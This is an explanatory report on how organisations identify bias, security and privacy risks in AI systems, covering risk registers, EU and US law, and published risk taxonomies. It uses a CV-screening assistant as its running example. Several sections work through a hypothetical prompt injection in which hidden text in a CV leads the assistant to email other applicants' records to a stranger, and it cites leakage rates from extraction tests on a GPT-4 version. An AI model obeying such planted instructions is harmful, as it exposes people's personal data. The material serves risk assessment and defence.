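# Identifying bias, security and privacy risks in AI systems: taxonomies, practice and the record on preventing incidents

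## What it means to identify the risks of an AI system

An AI system is a machine-based system that produces predictions, recommendations or decisions to meet objectives that people give it. Identifying its risks means working out how it could harm someone and recording the answer so that somebody can act on it. Organisations do this before they release a system and repeat it while the system is in use. *Overview of Risk Assessment and Management for Intelligent Systems* (Irigoyen, Daza et al., 2026) lists biased outcomes, privacy violations and cybersecurity weaknesses among the considerable risks that have come with the spread of AI. Bias here means that a system treats one group of people worse than another without good reason. A security vulnerability is a weakness that lets someone make the system do what its owner does not want. A privacy risk arises from the system gathering information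 about people, drawing conclusions from it or passing it on.

Suppose an employer buys an assistant for screening job applications. The assistant runs on a language model, a program trained on large amounts of text to generate text. It reads the CVs that applicants upload, searches an applicant database, scores and shortlists the applicants, and sends emails. It handles 10,000 applications a year, 6,000 from group A and 4,000 from group B; the groups might be men and women. The software company that supplies the assistant under its own name is the provider, and the employer, which uses it in its work, is the deployer.

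According to *AI and Human Oversight* (2025), the risk of an AI system depends on the decision it is used for, how much weight its output carries and what happens if the output is wrong. A list of such a product's functions is therefore not enough to judge how dangerous it is. A wrongly low score does limited damage if recruiters read every application themselves and treat the score as one opinion among several, but it ends the application if they open only the shortlist. Risk also depends, according to the same work, on whether anyone would notice the error in time. In hiring this is unlikely, because the employer never sees how the people it rejected would have done the job.

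### From hazard to harm

A hazard is a condition or property of a system that can lead to harm. An event is something that happens, and harm is the damage that people suffer from it. In the employer's case, the hazard is that the assistant has access to the database and an email account, and may follow text inside a CV as if the employer had written it. This hazard exists from the day the assistant is installed, even if the event never happens. The event occurs when a CV with hidden instructions arrives and the assistant emails other applicants' records to a stranger. The harm falls on those applicants, because the stranger has their home addresses and a current employer may find out that one of them is looking to leave.

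Risk adds likelihood and severity to this chain. Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, objects that writers on AI often use "hazard" and "risk" interchangeably, whereas engineers assess a risk by the probability and severity of a hazard becoming real. ISO/IEC Guide 51, the basis of many product-safety standards, similarly defines risk as a combination of how likely a harm is and how bad it would be. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) applies this definition to AI.

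Business managers often use a different definition. ISO's *Risk management* (2018), the general standard numbered ISO 31000, defines risk as the "effect of uncertainty on objectives". The objectives are the organisation's, and the effect can be good or bad. A leak of applicants' data then counts because the employer may face fines, lose trade or damage its reputation, whereas Guide 51 counts it because of what happens to the applicants. The US standards agency NIST connects the two in a draft of its Privacy Framework (NIST, 2025), which explains that individuals feel the direct impact and the organisation may then suffer losses as a result. Starting with individuals matters for bias and privacy because nearly everyone harmed is outside the organisation that keeps the list of risks, and an employer that looks only at its own losses will miss any harm that nobody sues over.

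The term "incident" applies when harm has occurred. In *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms*, a paper for the OECD, Perset and Aranda (2024) define an AI incident as an event, or a series of events, in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads directly or indirectly to harm. The harms they list include injury to health, disruption of critical infrastructure, damage to property, communities or the environment, and breaches of human rights or labour law. An unlawful pattern of rejections therefore counts as an incident even though nobody is physically hurt.

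The OECD paper uses "hazard" more broadly than engineers do. Perset and Aranda include near misses, so if a recruiter spots the email with the stolen records and deletes it unsent, that episode is an AI hazard. They also place hazards in a system's design, training and operating context, which is closer to the engineering sense. The engineering sense is more useful to someone searching a system before release, because a condition can be found before anything has gone wrong.

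A control is a measure that makes a harm less likely or less severe. Residual risk is the risk that remains once controls are in place. ISO adds in a note to its definition of control that a control may not always have the effect that people intend or assume.

### The order of the work

ISO 31000 sets out a sequence for identifying, analysing, evaluating, treating, monitoring and communicating risks of any kind. It provides guidelines, and organisations cannot be certified against it. ISO confirmed the standard in 2023 and has since marked it for revision.

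An organisation sets the scope before the first step. The employer has to decide whether to examine the language model alone or together with the database, the email account and the recruiters who read the scores. The wider scope is right in this case, because the leak described above depends on all of them. The employer also has to decide in advance how much risk it will accept.

Identification then produces the list of what could go wrong. Analysis estimates the likelihood and severity of each item, and evaluation compares those estimates with the limit the organisation set at the start. Some industries express such limits as numbers, and *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) gives examples. In US aviation, failures that would prevent a safe flight and landing should occur no more than once in a billion flight-hours. In the UK nuclear industry,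 a risk of death above one in 10,000 per plant-year is unacceptable, and one below one in a million is broadly acceptable. According to the paper, harms to fundamental rights, such as discrimination, are much harder to quantify in this way.

Treatment means deciding how to respond to a risk. Under the NIST draft, an organisation can reduce a risk, share or transfer it, avoid it, or accept it. The employer could avoid the email leak by removing the assistant's ability to send emails. It could also buy insurance, which transfers the cost. Insurance does nothing for the applicants, so Ziosi and colleagues, who write about safety, do not count transfer or acceptance as mitigation. Monitoring follows treatment, and the organisation repeats the whole process whenever the system, its users or its surroundings change.

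### One row of a risk register

This work produces a risk register, which is an organisation's own record of its systems' risks, with scores, controls and owners. Here is one row for the screening assistant, with each column of the register shown as a line.

| Column | Entry |
|---|---|
| Cause | The assistant may follow text inside a CV as an instruction; it can read the applicant database and send emails |
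| Event | Someone uploads a CV with hidden instructions, and the assistant emails other applicants' records to that person |
| Harm | Strangers obtain addresses and job histories; present employers may learn who is looking for work |
| Who is harmed | Other applicants; indirectly, the employer |
| Likelihood before controls | About once a year |
| Severity before controls | Up to 10,000 people in one event |
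| Controls | The database releases at most 20 records for each CV; a recruiter reads every email before it goes out |
| Owner | Head of recruitment |
| Residual risk | About once in ten years, up to 20 people in one event |

The register should state the assumptions behind these figures. If one CV in 2,000 carries hidden instructions, 10,000 applications a year will include five such CVs. If one in five succeeds, the employer can expect one leak a year. If recruiters catch nine in ten of the resulting emails, the rate falls to 0.1 a year, or one leak in ten years. The limit of 20 records makes each leak smaller without changing how many occur. Together, the two controls reduce the expected number of people exposed from 10,000 a year to two (0.1 × 20).

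The weakest figure is the estimate that recruiters will stop nine in ten of the emails that contain another applicant's details. If the assistant writes to every applicant once, recruiters will have about 40 emails to read each working day. Nearly all will be harmless, so recruiters will soon stop reading closely. The employer can test the control by planting emails that contain another applicant's details and counting how many the recruiters stop. Until it does, the last line of the row is untested. Likelihood and severity scores also have other faults, which multiplying them does not remove.

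A row can be checked only if its cause can be traced. *With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities* (2025) offers a method for systems that act through tools, as the assistant does. Each risk should start from an element of the system, pass through a failure mode (the agent fails, an outsider manipulates it, or a tool malfunctions) and end in a safety or security hazard. The CV row fits this pattern because the assistant's power to send emails lets an outsider manipulate it into exposing data. Some combinations make no sense, and the paper suggests keeping only risks that research or industry cases support. This is a sensible way to shorten the list, but it also removes harms that have no precedent yet.

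Long explanations do not fit in a table, so NIST's guidance on cybersecurity registers, *Identifying and Estimating Cybersecurity Risk for Enterprise Risk Management* (Quinn, Ivy and colleagues, 2025), pairs the register with a fuller "risk detail record". The guidance also describes registers as helpful for privacy risks. Ziosi and colleagues propose that the register also state its scope and assumptions, the method that found each risk, and what has changed between versions. If the employer later connects the assistant to its payroll system, a reader can see that the CV row dates from before the connection. In a draft for NIST, *Enterprise Impact of Information and Communications Technology Risk*, Witte (2026) recommends using registers for single systems to build an overview for senior management.

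### Taxonomies, registers and incident databases

People usually start a risk register from a taxonomy, one of many published schemes that sort possible risks into named categories. A taxonomy might contain the entry "exposure of personal information", but it gives no likelihood, control or owner for that entry because it does not describe a particular system. Khlaaf criticises attempts to collect all the possible harms of machine-learning models because such collections do not show how a harm applies to a given system, how probable it is there, or how to find it. Ziosi and colleagues report that taxonomies reduce blind spots and give people a shared picture of the risks, but can look complete when they are not.

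An incident database records cases that have already happened. Two well-known examples are the AI Incident Database and the OECD's monitor, which collects incidents from public sources, according to the OECD web article *Name it to tame it*. Searching such a database for "recruitment" would give the employer real events to compare with its own list, but not reliable frequencies. Many databases depend on voluntary reports, as Ziosi and colleagues point out, so they may contain the cases that drew the most attention and miss the most probable or most severe ones. Hiring bias is likely to be underreported, because a rejected applicant has no way of knowing that a hundred others in the same group were rejected too, and so does not report an incident.

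### Why bias, security and privacy need separate searches

Bias can arise while the assistant does its ordinary work, without an attacker or a malfunction, and a single decision rarely reveals it. Suppose two groups are equally qualified, but the assistant shortlists 20% of group A and 15% of group B. A recruiter who looks at ten applicants from each group would expect to find two shortlisted from group A and one or two from group B, a difference too small to suggest bias. Over the year, the assistant shortlists 1,200 people from group A and 600 from group B. At group A's rate, it would have shortlisted 800 from group B, so 200 people have lost a chance at the job. The OECD definition allows for this by including a series of events, and Perset and Aranda add that smaller incidents can accumulate into a serious one. Identifying bias therefore requires data on many decisions and a record of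 who belongs to which group.

Counting ordinary cases is nearly useless for assessing security. The assistant could process 10,000 honest CVs without a fault and still give up the database in response to a malicious one. A careless setting can also leave a database open, but a security failure usually involves an attacker, who will look for the one input that works. Khlaaf describes safety work as protecting the surroundings from the system, and security work as protecting the system from hostile surroundings. Security testers have to think like the attacker and try inputs that no ordinary applicant would send.

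People can lose privacy even when no one attacks a system and it works as intended. The NIST draft gives the example of smart electricity meters, which record household consumption in such detail that the readings can show how people behave at home. People could feel watched even though the meters worked properly. NIST (2026) released the final version of the framework on 8 December 2026. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *NIST updates privacy guidance on how AI can infer sensitive details* that it keeps this example and covers models that infer sensitive details about a person. The screening assistant might guess from a two-year gap in a CV that an applicant has been ill, and add the guess to the notes that recruiters read. Checking for security breaches will not find this problem, because no data has left the organisation, and neither will comparing shortlisting rates. Finding it requires tracing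 what data the assistant collects, what it can infer and who sees the result. NIST expects an assessment to find problems even in organisations that comply fully with the law.

The searches can still find the same event. When the CV with hidden instructions makes the assistant email out other people's records, the event is a security failure because an outsider has taken control of a function that belongs to the employer, and a privacy failure because personal information has reached someone who should not have it. NIST's draft places such events in an overlap between cybersecurity and privacy risk, and lists prompt injection (planting instructions in a model's input) among the attacks that could make an AI system reveal information about individuals.

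The two searches suggest different fixes. A security tester asks how text in a CV could control an email account, and would restrict what the assistant may do after reading an outside document. A privacy reviewer asks why the assistant had access to 10,000 records, and whether the employer still needs the records of applicants it rejected months ago. Deleting those old records limits the harm even if the attack succeeds. If the security and privacy teams keep separate registers, the event belongs in both, with cross-references and one named owner. Otherwise each team may assume the other has dealt with it.

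## What laws and standards require organisations to assess

Several laws require the employer in the example, or its supplier, to write parts of a risk register. Most of these duties fall on the provider in the EU and on the employer in the United States, where they vary from place to place. No single law requires one company to look for bias, security and privacy risks together.

### What the provider must look for under the EU AI Act

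The EU AI Act, in force since August 2024, applies its heaviest duties to "high-risk" systems. Annex III lists uses that count as high-risk, including employment, as the National Law Review notes. An assistant that scores and shortlists job applicants is therefore high-risk.

Article 9 obliges the provider to run a risk management system for as long as the product exists. The consolidated text in the European Commission's *Article 9* sets out four steps. The provider identifies the known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety or fundamental rights when people use the system as intended. It then estimates and evaluates the risks of intended use and reasonably foreseeable misuse, adds any risks that show up in data from after release, and adopts measures in response. For the assistant, lower scores for group B are a risk of intended use, while a CV with hidden instructions is misuse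 that a provider could reasonably be expected to foresee.

The article covers only risks that the provider can reasonably reduce through design, development or technical information. If recruiters stop opening applications outside the shortlist, the provider can warn against the habit but cannot prevent it through design. The remaining risk must be "judged to be acceptable". The article does not say what level of risk is acceptable or who judges it, so in practice the provider decides, at least until an authority disagrees.

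The rules on testing are more concrete. The provider must test the system before release against metrics and probabilistic thresholds set in advance. For example, it might allow at most one in 100 CVs with hidden instructions to trigger an email. If one in five does, as assumed in the register row, the assistant fails the test. But the only limit on the provider's choice of threshold is that it must suit the system's purpose.

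Article 10 requires the provider to examine its training, validation and testing data for biases that could harm health, safety or fundamental rights or lead to unlawful discrimination, and to take steps to detect, prevent and reduce them. The provider therefore needs to know who belongs to which group, but EU data protection law restricts the use of "special categories" of data such as ethnic origin, religion and health. Sex is not one of them, so comparing men with women is easier. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, gave employers and other deployers an exception for bias checks that providers of high-risk systems already had. Anyone using the exception must show that synthetic or anonymised data would not be enough, restrict access to the data, delete it afterwards and record why they needed it.

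Two limits on the exception matter for hiring. Deployers may check for bias but are not required to. Whoever holds the sensitive data may not pass it to other parties, so on a plain reading the employer cannot give its applicants' ethnic data to the provider for testing, even though the provider has the duty to look for bias.

Article 15 covers security, requiring a high-risk system to withstand outsiders who exploit its weaknesses to change its use, outputs or performance. It mentions tampering with training data and crafting inputs to cause errors. It does not name prompt injection, but its general wording covers it. Under the Omnibus, a system that meets the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, a law on the security of digital products, can also count as meeting Article 15.

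Often the provider has built its product on another company's language model and knows little about how that company trained it. The two companies must therefore agree in writing on what information and technical access the provider will get.

The provider records all this in technical documentation and keeps it ready for the authorities. The employer receives instructions for use that describe the known risks, and the public sees little more than an entry in an EU database. Bodies responsible for equality law can obtain the documentation through the market surveillance authority, the national office that enforces the Act. Nobody outside the company has to check the documentation before a hiring system goes on sale. The Omnibus states that, among the uses in Annex III, outside assessment currently applies only to biometric systems.

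### What the employer must assess in the EU

The European Commission's *Article 27* requires some deployers to assess a system's impact on fundamental rights before they first use it. The duty applies only to public bodies, private organisations that provide public services, and deployers that use AI for credit scoring or for life and health insurance. The Commission's *Recital 96* gives education, healthcare, social services, housing and the administration of justice as examples of public services. A city council that bought the screening assistant would have to do this assessment. An ordinary private employer would not, although the harm to a rejected applicant is the same.

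The council would describe how and how often it will use the assistant, who is likely to be affected, what harms they face, how staff will oversee the system, and what happens if harm occurs, including how people can complain. It would send the results to the market surveillance authority and update the assessment when the facts change.

A private employer still has duties as a deployer. According to Taylor Wessing's summary, it must tell workers and their representatives before it introduces a high-risk system, and tell applicants that the system plays a part in decisions about them. An employer can fulfil both duties without looking for any risks.

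The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, fills part of this gap. Article 35 requires a data protection impact assessment before any use of personal data that is likely to pose a high risk to people. According to Irigoyen and colleagues, that includes AI-driven profiling and automated decisions. The duty falls on the "controller", the organisation that decides why and how to use the data. Here that is the employer, which must describe the processing, justify it as necessary and proportionate, assess the risks to people's rights and freedoms, and set out its safeguards. The assessment should cover why the assistant can read 10,000 records and its tendency to infer illness from a gap in a CV.

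The privacy assessment usually stays inside the organisation. If a high risk remains despite the safeguards, the employer must consult the data protection authority before starting. Because the employer rates the remaining risk itself, it largely decides whether the authority hears about it. If a deployer must assess both privacy and fundamental rights, the Omnibus lets it reuse parts of the privacy assessment in the fundamental rights assessment.

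### Dates and incident reports

The duties for Annex III systems were due to start on 2 August 2026. The Omnibus took effect six days earlier and moved the date to 2 December 2027, because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. Duties for high-risk AI in products such as medical devices start on 2 August 2028. The GDPR has applied since 2018, so the employer cannot put off its privacy assessment.

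The Act will apply to systems already on the market before the new date only if their design changes significantly after it, as Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) also notes. If one copy is sold before that date, the exemption covers every later copy of the same type and model. A provider that first sells an assistant in November 2027 could keep selling it unchanged for years without carrying out the Article 9 steps. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. Providers often update language-model products, so whether these stay exempt will depend largely on which updates count as significant.

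Article 73 adds a duty to report serious incidents. These include serious harm to health, property or the environment, and infringements of fundamental rights, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. The provider must report to the market surveillance authority once it has established that its system caused or probably caused the incident. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73*, the provider generally has 15 days from when it or the deployer becomes aware of the incident, but only 10 if someone has died and two for a widespread infringement or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. The provider must then investigate and correct the fault.

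That page still gives August 2026 as the starting date. Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank, gives 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems. The later date makes more sense, since the rules that define a system as high-risk do not apply before then.

The 15 days begin only once someone is aware of the problem, and bias can go unnoticed. The employer whose assistant deprives 200 people in group B of their place on the shortlist will learn of it only by comparing the groups. A leak of applicants' records is easier to notice, and the GDPR already obliges the employer to report most such breaches to the data protection authority within 72 hours.

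### The United States

No general federal law requires a private employer to assess an AI system before using it. Federal law does prohibit some employment practices that put a group at a disadvantage, even if the employer doesn't intend to discriminate. Lawyers call this disparate impact. An executive order of April 2025 directed federal agencies to give low priority to enforcing this rule, and the agency that handles job discrimination complaints later moved to close pending cases that rested on it. The rule remains in the statute and rejected applicants can still sue, but they would have to find the pattern of disadvantage without the government's help.

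New York City's Local Law 144 is the narrowest of these rules and the most public. Since July 2023, it has barred employers from using an automated hiring tool unless an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. The auditor compares how often the tool selects people of each sex, race and ethnicity. The employer must publish a summary of the results and notify candidates before using the tool. Compliance has been patchy, and the law does not require auditors to test for age or disability bias or to assess security or privacy risks.

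Colorado, by contrast, repealed its AI Act of 2024 before it took effect, and the replacement drops the act's duty of care and annual impact assessments, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework*. Under the replacement, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), the developer must give deployers a description of the tool's intended uses, training data, known limitations and known risks. The employer must tell applicants about the tool and, within 30 days of a rejection, explain what part it played. Applicants can then ask for a review by a trained person who does not simply default to the tool's output, but only as far as this is "commercially reasonable". The assistant leaves 8,200 of its 10,000 applicants off the shortlist each year, and every Colorado resident among them would be due an explanation.

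The word "known" weakens the developer's duty to disclose bias, because a developer that never tests for bias has nothing to disclose. The old law's annual assessments would have made it harder for an employer to remain unaware of bias.

Colorado's new law takes effect on 1 January 2027 unless a lawsuit by the AI company xAI delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026). In mid-2026 LawFuel described a court order that suspends enforcement until 14 days after a ruling on a motion xAI had yet to file. Only the attorney general can enforce the law. Until 2030 a company gets 60 days' notice and a chance to correct a violation, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology*.

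Since October 2025, regulations under California's employment discrimination law have expressly covered automated hiring tools. They do not require employers to test for bias, but a court may consider whether they did. The state's privacy regulations, in force since January 2026, do require an assessment. A business large enough to fall under the state's privacy law must weigh the risks to people's privacy against the benefits before it uses an automated tool for important decisions, including hiring. For uses that began before 2026, it has until the end of 2027 to complete the assessment. It must also send the state a summary and provide the full assessment on request.

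### Voluntary standards

Organisations turn to standards when they want a method or have to show customers that they use one. NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework 1.0* (2023), which is voluntary and suits any sector, divides the work into four functions. "Govern" covers policies and responsibilities across the organisation. "Map" establishes what a system is for, whom it affects and what could go wrong. "Measure" tests and tracks those risks, and "manage" deals with them in order of priority. For the assistant, mapping would identify the hidden-instruction problem, measuring would show how often the attack works, and managing would limit the records the assistant can reach.

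NIST is revising the framework. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 instructed NIST to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change. In version 1.0, the characteristics of trustworthy systems include being fair "with their harmful biases managed", and one category under "govern" calls for diversity in the teams that look for risks. That category seems unlikely to remain in the revised version. If it is removed, an employer could still use version 1.0, but current federal guidance would no longer support everything in it.

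The international standards bodies ISO and IEC publish three relevant documents. ISO/IEC 42001 sets requirements for an AI management system, including risk and impact assessments, and organisations can be certified against it. The other two provide guidance. ISO/IEC 23894 adapts ISO 31000, the general risk management standard, to AI, and ISO/IEC 42005 explains how to assess a system's effects on individuals and society. Certification to ISO/IEC 42001 confirms that an organisation has a process for finding risks, but a certified organisation can still produce a biased assistant.

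The EU plans "harmonised" standards of its own, and a provider that follows them will be presumed to comply with the AI Act. *AI Risk Ontologies for the EU AI Act Compliance* (Golpayegani, Pandit and colleagues, 2026) reports that the deadline for publishing the standards has passed without the full list appearing. The paper treats 42001 and 23894 as strong candidates and uses them in the meantime.

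### Who owes what for the screening assistant

Suppose the employer is a large private company that recruits in all these places, and that the provider releases the assistant after 2 December 2027.

| Rules | Provider | Employer | Who else sees the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Risk management, bias examination and security work before release; incident reports | Notice to workers and applicants; no rights assessment | Authorities; the employer sees the instructions for use |
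| GDPR | Helps the employer with information | Privacy impact assessment before first use | The data protection authority, if a high risk remains |
| New York City | No duty | Independent bias audit every year | The public, in summary |
| Colorado | Description of known risks | Notices, explanations and human review; no assessment | Applicants see the notices |
| California privacy rules | Possibly its own assessment, if it trains the tool on personal data | Risk assessment before use | The state |
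| NIST and ISO/IEC | Voluntary | Voluntary | Anyone the company chooses to show |

Nobody in the table has to test the assistant for prompt injection in the employer's own setup, where it is connected to the employer's database and email account. The provider tests the product it sells. The employer's privacy assessment should mention the risk of a leak, but a single sentence is enough, and nobody has to test for one by uploading a malicious CV.

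### Who decides what to look for

There are good reasons to let companies assess themselves. The provider knows how the assistant works and the employer knows how recruiters use it, while a legislator knows neither. Risks also change faster than laws do. A test prescribed by law can miss serious risks. An assistant could pass New York's audit every year and still mark down older applicants or email out the database. NIST designed its framework to be flexible so that organisations of any size and sector could use it.

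The objection to self-assessment is that the company chooses what to look for, how hard to look and how much risk to accept, and it benefits from finding little. Even a provider acting in good faith, if it has a release deadline to meet, will test the groups for which it already has data and set thresholds it expects to meet. Readers of the finished assessment cannot tell which risks the company never looked for.

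Canada's federal government limits this freedom for its own departments. Before a department automates decisions about people, it must answer 51 questions about risk and 34 about safeguards, as Irigoyen and colleagues describe. The answers produce a score from level I to level IV, and level IV requires outside reviewers. Departments answer the questions themselves, but they cannot skip any, and the government publishes the results. Outsiders can dispute the answers. The same approach would suit hiring tools. Companies would have to complete a short list of checks, including a comparison between groups and a test attack on the installed system, and could add any other risks they find. The EU comes closest to this on paper, but it lets providers set the thresholds and keeps most results out of public view.

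## Choosing among the published risk taxonomies

A company that decides for itself which risks to look for needs a list to start from. At least 74 general lists exist, but they overlap and use the same words for different things. Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2026) point out in *The AI risk repository* that "privacy" can refer to a model leaking its training data or to citizens' freedom from government surveillance.

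### Building the MIT AI Risk Repository

The most thorough attempt to combine the lists is the MIT AI Risk Repository, a public database that researchers at MIT and the University of Queensland maintain. In April 2024 the compilers searched an index of academic literature and seven preprint servers for documents that propose a general classification of AI risks. This search, along with reference lists and expert suggestions, yielded 17,288 documents. They screened 7,945 of these by title and abstract, using software that learns from reviewers' decisions to put the most promising documents first. They stopped when further screening seemed unlikely to find more, read 91 documents in full and accepted 43. By December 2025 experts and users had proposed another 122, of which the compilers accepted 31, bringing the total to 74 frameworks, nearly all published after 2020.

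The compilers excluded non-English documents and those covering only one sector or one kind of risk. The repository therefore lacks even good taxonomies that cover only hiring or only bias.

The compilers copied every category and subcategory of risk from each framework, in its original wording and with a page number, which produced 1,725 entries. They did not merge duplicates, so this figure overstates the number of distinct risks, although it is often quoted as a number of risks. Galdon Clavell, Accuosto and Gohar (2026) note in *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* that the same idea is repeated for each framework that contains it. They also object that the entries mix ways for harm to arise, such as "dataset bias", with harms themselves, such as "discriminatory outcomes".

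The compilers sorted the entries using a method called best-fit framework synthesis. They chose the existing scheme that seemed to fit best, tried to place the entries in it, changed the categories where entries did not fit, and repeated this until the scheme could hold the entries. They did this twice, because some frameworks sort risks by cause and others by the resulting harm, and no single scheme could hold both. For causes, they started from a 2016 taxonomy by the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy. For harms, they started from a 2022 taxonomy that Laura Weidinger and colleagues at DeepMind had used to sort language-model risks into six areas. Attacks on AI systems were among the most common entries that did not fit the DeepMind taxonomy, so the compilers changed the scheme to include them. They acknowledge that starting from an existing scheme is quicker than building categories from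 nothing, but that it shapes the result.

### Sorting by cause and by harm

The causal taxonomy has three variables, and each risk gets exactly one value for each.

- **Entity**: a human causes the risk, an AI system causes it, or "other". The last covers unclear cases and risks that arise from the interaction of the two.
- **Intent**: the outcome is an expected result of pursuing a goal (intentional), an unexpected one (unintentional), or the source does not specify.
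- **Timing**: the risk occurs before deployment, after it, or at both stages or an unspecified one.

The domain taxonomy has seven domains and 24 subdomains.

| Domain | Subdomains |
|---|---|
| 1 Discrimination and toxicity | 1.1 unfair discrimination and misrepresentation; 1.2 exposure to toxic content; 1.3 unequal performance across groups |
| 2 Privacy and security | 2.1 compromise of privacy by obtaining, leaking or correctly inferring sensitive information; 2.2 AI system security vulnerabilities and attacks |
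| 3 Misinformation | 3.1 false or misleading information; 3.2 pollution of the information ecosystem and loss of consensus reality |
| 4 Malicious actors and misuse | 4.1 disinformation, surveillance and influence at scale; 4.2 cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm; 4.3 fraud, scams and targeted manipulation |
| 5 Human-computer interaction | 5.1 overreliance and unsafe use; 5.2 loss of human agency and autonomy |
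| 6 Socioeconomic and environmental harm | 6.1 power centralisation and unfair distribution of benefits; 6.2 inequality and decline in employment quality; 6.3 devaluation of human effort; 6.4 competitive dynamics; 6.5 governance failure; 6.6 environmental harm |
| 7 AI system safety, failures and limitations | 7.1 AI pursuing its own goals against human goals or values; 7.2 dangerous capabilities; 7.3 lack of capability or robustness; 7.4 lack of transparency or interpretability; 7.5 AI welfare and rights; 7.6 multi-agent risks |

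Bias belongs in subdomains 1.1 (unfair discrimination) and 1.3 (unequal performance). The screening assistant would fall under 1.1 if it scored equally qualified applicants from group B lower, and under 1.3 if it misread the CVs of people who write in a second language more often than other CVs. Privacy has one subdomain, 2.1, which covers both the leak of applicants' records and, as its title specifies, a correct guess that a two-year gap in a CV means illness. If the applicant spent those two years travelling, the wrong guess harms them just as much, but the risk fits better under false information.

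Security in 2.2 means attacks on AI systems, while attacks that people carry out with the help of AI are in 4.2. Some causes of the harms in the employer's register also fall under other domains. For example, recruiters who stop reading the assistant's emails closely are a case of overreliance (5.1). Someone who reads only domains 1 and 2 because the assignment was "bias, security and privacy" would miss that cause.

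### Schemes built on other principles

IBM sorts risks by where they originate. *AI Risk Atlas* (Bagehorn, Brimijoin and colleagues, 2025) describes the March 2025 version, in which risks come from the input, from inference (the stage at which the finished model processes a request), from the output, or from non-technical sources such as poor documentation. IBM has since added a category for agents, which are systems that act through tools. "Data bias" and "personal information in data" both fall under training data, which is part of the input category, and "prompt injection attack" falls under inference. This order suits developers because it follows data through a model, and different engineers usually look after different parts of that path. The non-technical group also includes faults in the risk work itself, such as testing with inputs unlike those the system will receive in use. An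 employer would make this mistake by testing the assistant only on neatly formatted English CVs.

Eticas, an auditing firm, sorts risks by what an auditor can test. Its taxonomy has 10 categories, 21 sub-groups and 70 subcategories, which Galdon Clavell and colleagues drew from audits of more than fifty AI systems in twelve sectors. To set the subcategories, the firm splits any risk that needs two different test methods and merges risks that auditors would always test together. Within bias, for instance, auditors test for unequal outcomes with statistics on groups, for demeaning portrayals by having someone read the content, and for feedback loops by monitoring the system over time.

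The firm also separates a risk from its mechanisms, the ways in which it can occur. Galdon Clavell and colleagues grade one risk, leakage of personal data, using published benchmark results for an early version of the language model GPT-4. With email addresses in its input, the model revealed none when a tester simply asked for them, 51% after the tester had shown it one example of such a disclosure, and 84% after three. The worst result determines the grade, which in this case is E, the lowest. Averaging the results to 45% would have hidden that the model withheld all the addresses only when the tester showed it no examples.

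Eticas sells audits, so its argument that the field lacks a taxonomy auditors can use warrants some caution. It publishes 32 of the 70 subcategories and withholds most of its test methods. Outsiders can therefore adopt the names and definitions but must devise most of the tests themselves.

NIST's *Generative AI Profile* of July 2024, numbered AI 600-1, is a supplement to its risk management framework and lists twelve risks that generative AI creates or makes worse:

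1. information on, or capabilities for, chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons
2. confabulation (confidently stated falsehoods)
3. dangerous, violent or hateful content
4. data privacy
5. environmental impacts
6. harmful bias and homogenisation
7. human-AI configuration, which includes overreliance
8. information integrity
9. information security
10. intellectual property
11. obscene, degrading or abusive content
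12. value chain and component integration

NIST's list of twelve risks has one entry each for bias, privacy and security. The security entry covers both attacks on AI systems and attacks that AI makes easier, which the MIT compilers list separately. Galdon Clavell and colleagues checked their own taxonomy against the NIST list and found that it covers seven of the risks directly and four in part, but does not cover intellectual property as such. They chose this list because it is short and because NIST had no stake in the result. Any organisation can run the same check on its own risk register in an afternoon.

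*The AI Model Risk Catalog* (Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues, 2025) summarises an older scheme, in which Weidinger and colleagues (2023) distinguished three layers where people should look for harm. The capability layer covers a system's technical features, the human-interaction layer covers what happens when people use it, and the systemic layer covers its effects on the wider setting. The layers are too broad to serve as entries in a risk register, but they are useful to a provider that tests only the model, because a harm may first become visible when recruiters use the scores, or when hundreds of employers use the same assistant and reject the same people.

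### One CV under each scheme

The CV with hidden instructions, which makes the assistant email other applicants' records to a stranger, shows how far these schemes differ.

| Scheme | Where the CV belongs |
|---|---|
| MIT, by cause | Human and intentional, or AI and unintentional, or "other"; after deployment, though the weakness is older |
| MIT, by domain | 2.2, security vulnerabilities and attacks, or 2.1, compromise of privacy |
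| IBM | Prompt injection attack, under inference; the agent category for the email |
| Eticas | Attacks specific to AI, leakage of sensitive information, or autonomous actions and tool use |
| NIST AI 600-1 | Information security and data privacy |
| Weidinger and colleagues (2023) | Capability, if the assistant obeys the text; human interaction, if a recruiter approves the email |

The causal taxonomy gives the least consistent classification. A reader who regards the attacker as the cause will choose "human, intentional", because the attacker meant the leak to happen. Another will choose "AI, unintentional", because the assistant sent the email and neither the provider nor the employer wanted that. A third may decide that the leak needed both and choose "other". All three readings fit the definitions. The timing is also unclear, because the AI Incident Database, which applies the MIT taxonomies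 to incidents, gives weaknesses from coding errors as an example of a pre-deployment risk, and the assistant had its weakness before anyone uploaded a CV.

These labels suggest different remedies. Someone who blames the attacker will think of filtering uploads, while someone who blames the assistant will think of removing its access to email. If a register row has separate entries for cause, event and harm, each entry can have its own label, and nobody has to choose between them.

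The CV still fits more than one category in Eticas's taxonomy, even though the firm distinguishes risks from mechanisms. The leak is the risk and the injection is the mechanism, but the security category has a sub-group for attacks such as data poisoning, which are also mechanisms. For a tool that screens CVs, Galdon Clavell and colleagues give bias, privacy, governance and transparency as a first selection of categories. Leaving out security and agents may be reasonable for a program that only produces scores, but an employer who used the same selection for an assistant with a database and an email account would not look for the hidden instructions.

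### How consistently people and models classify risks

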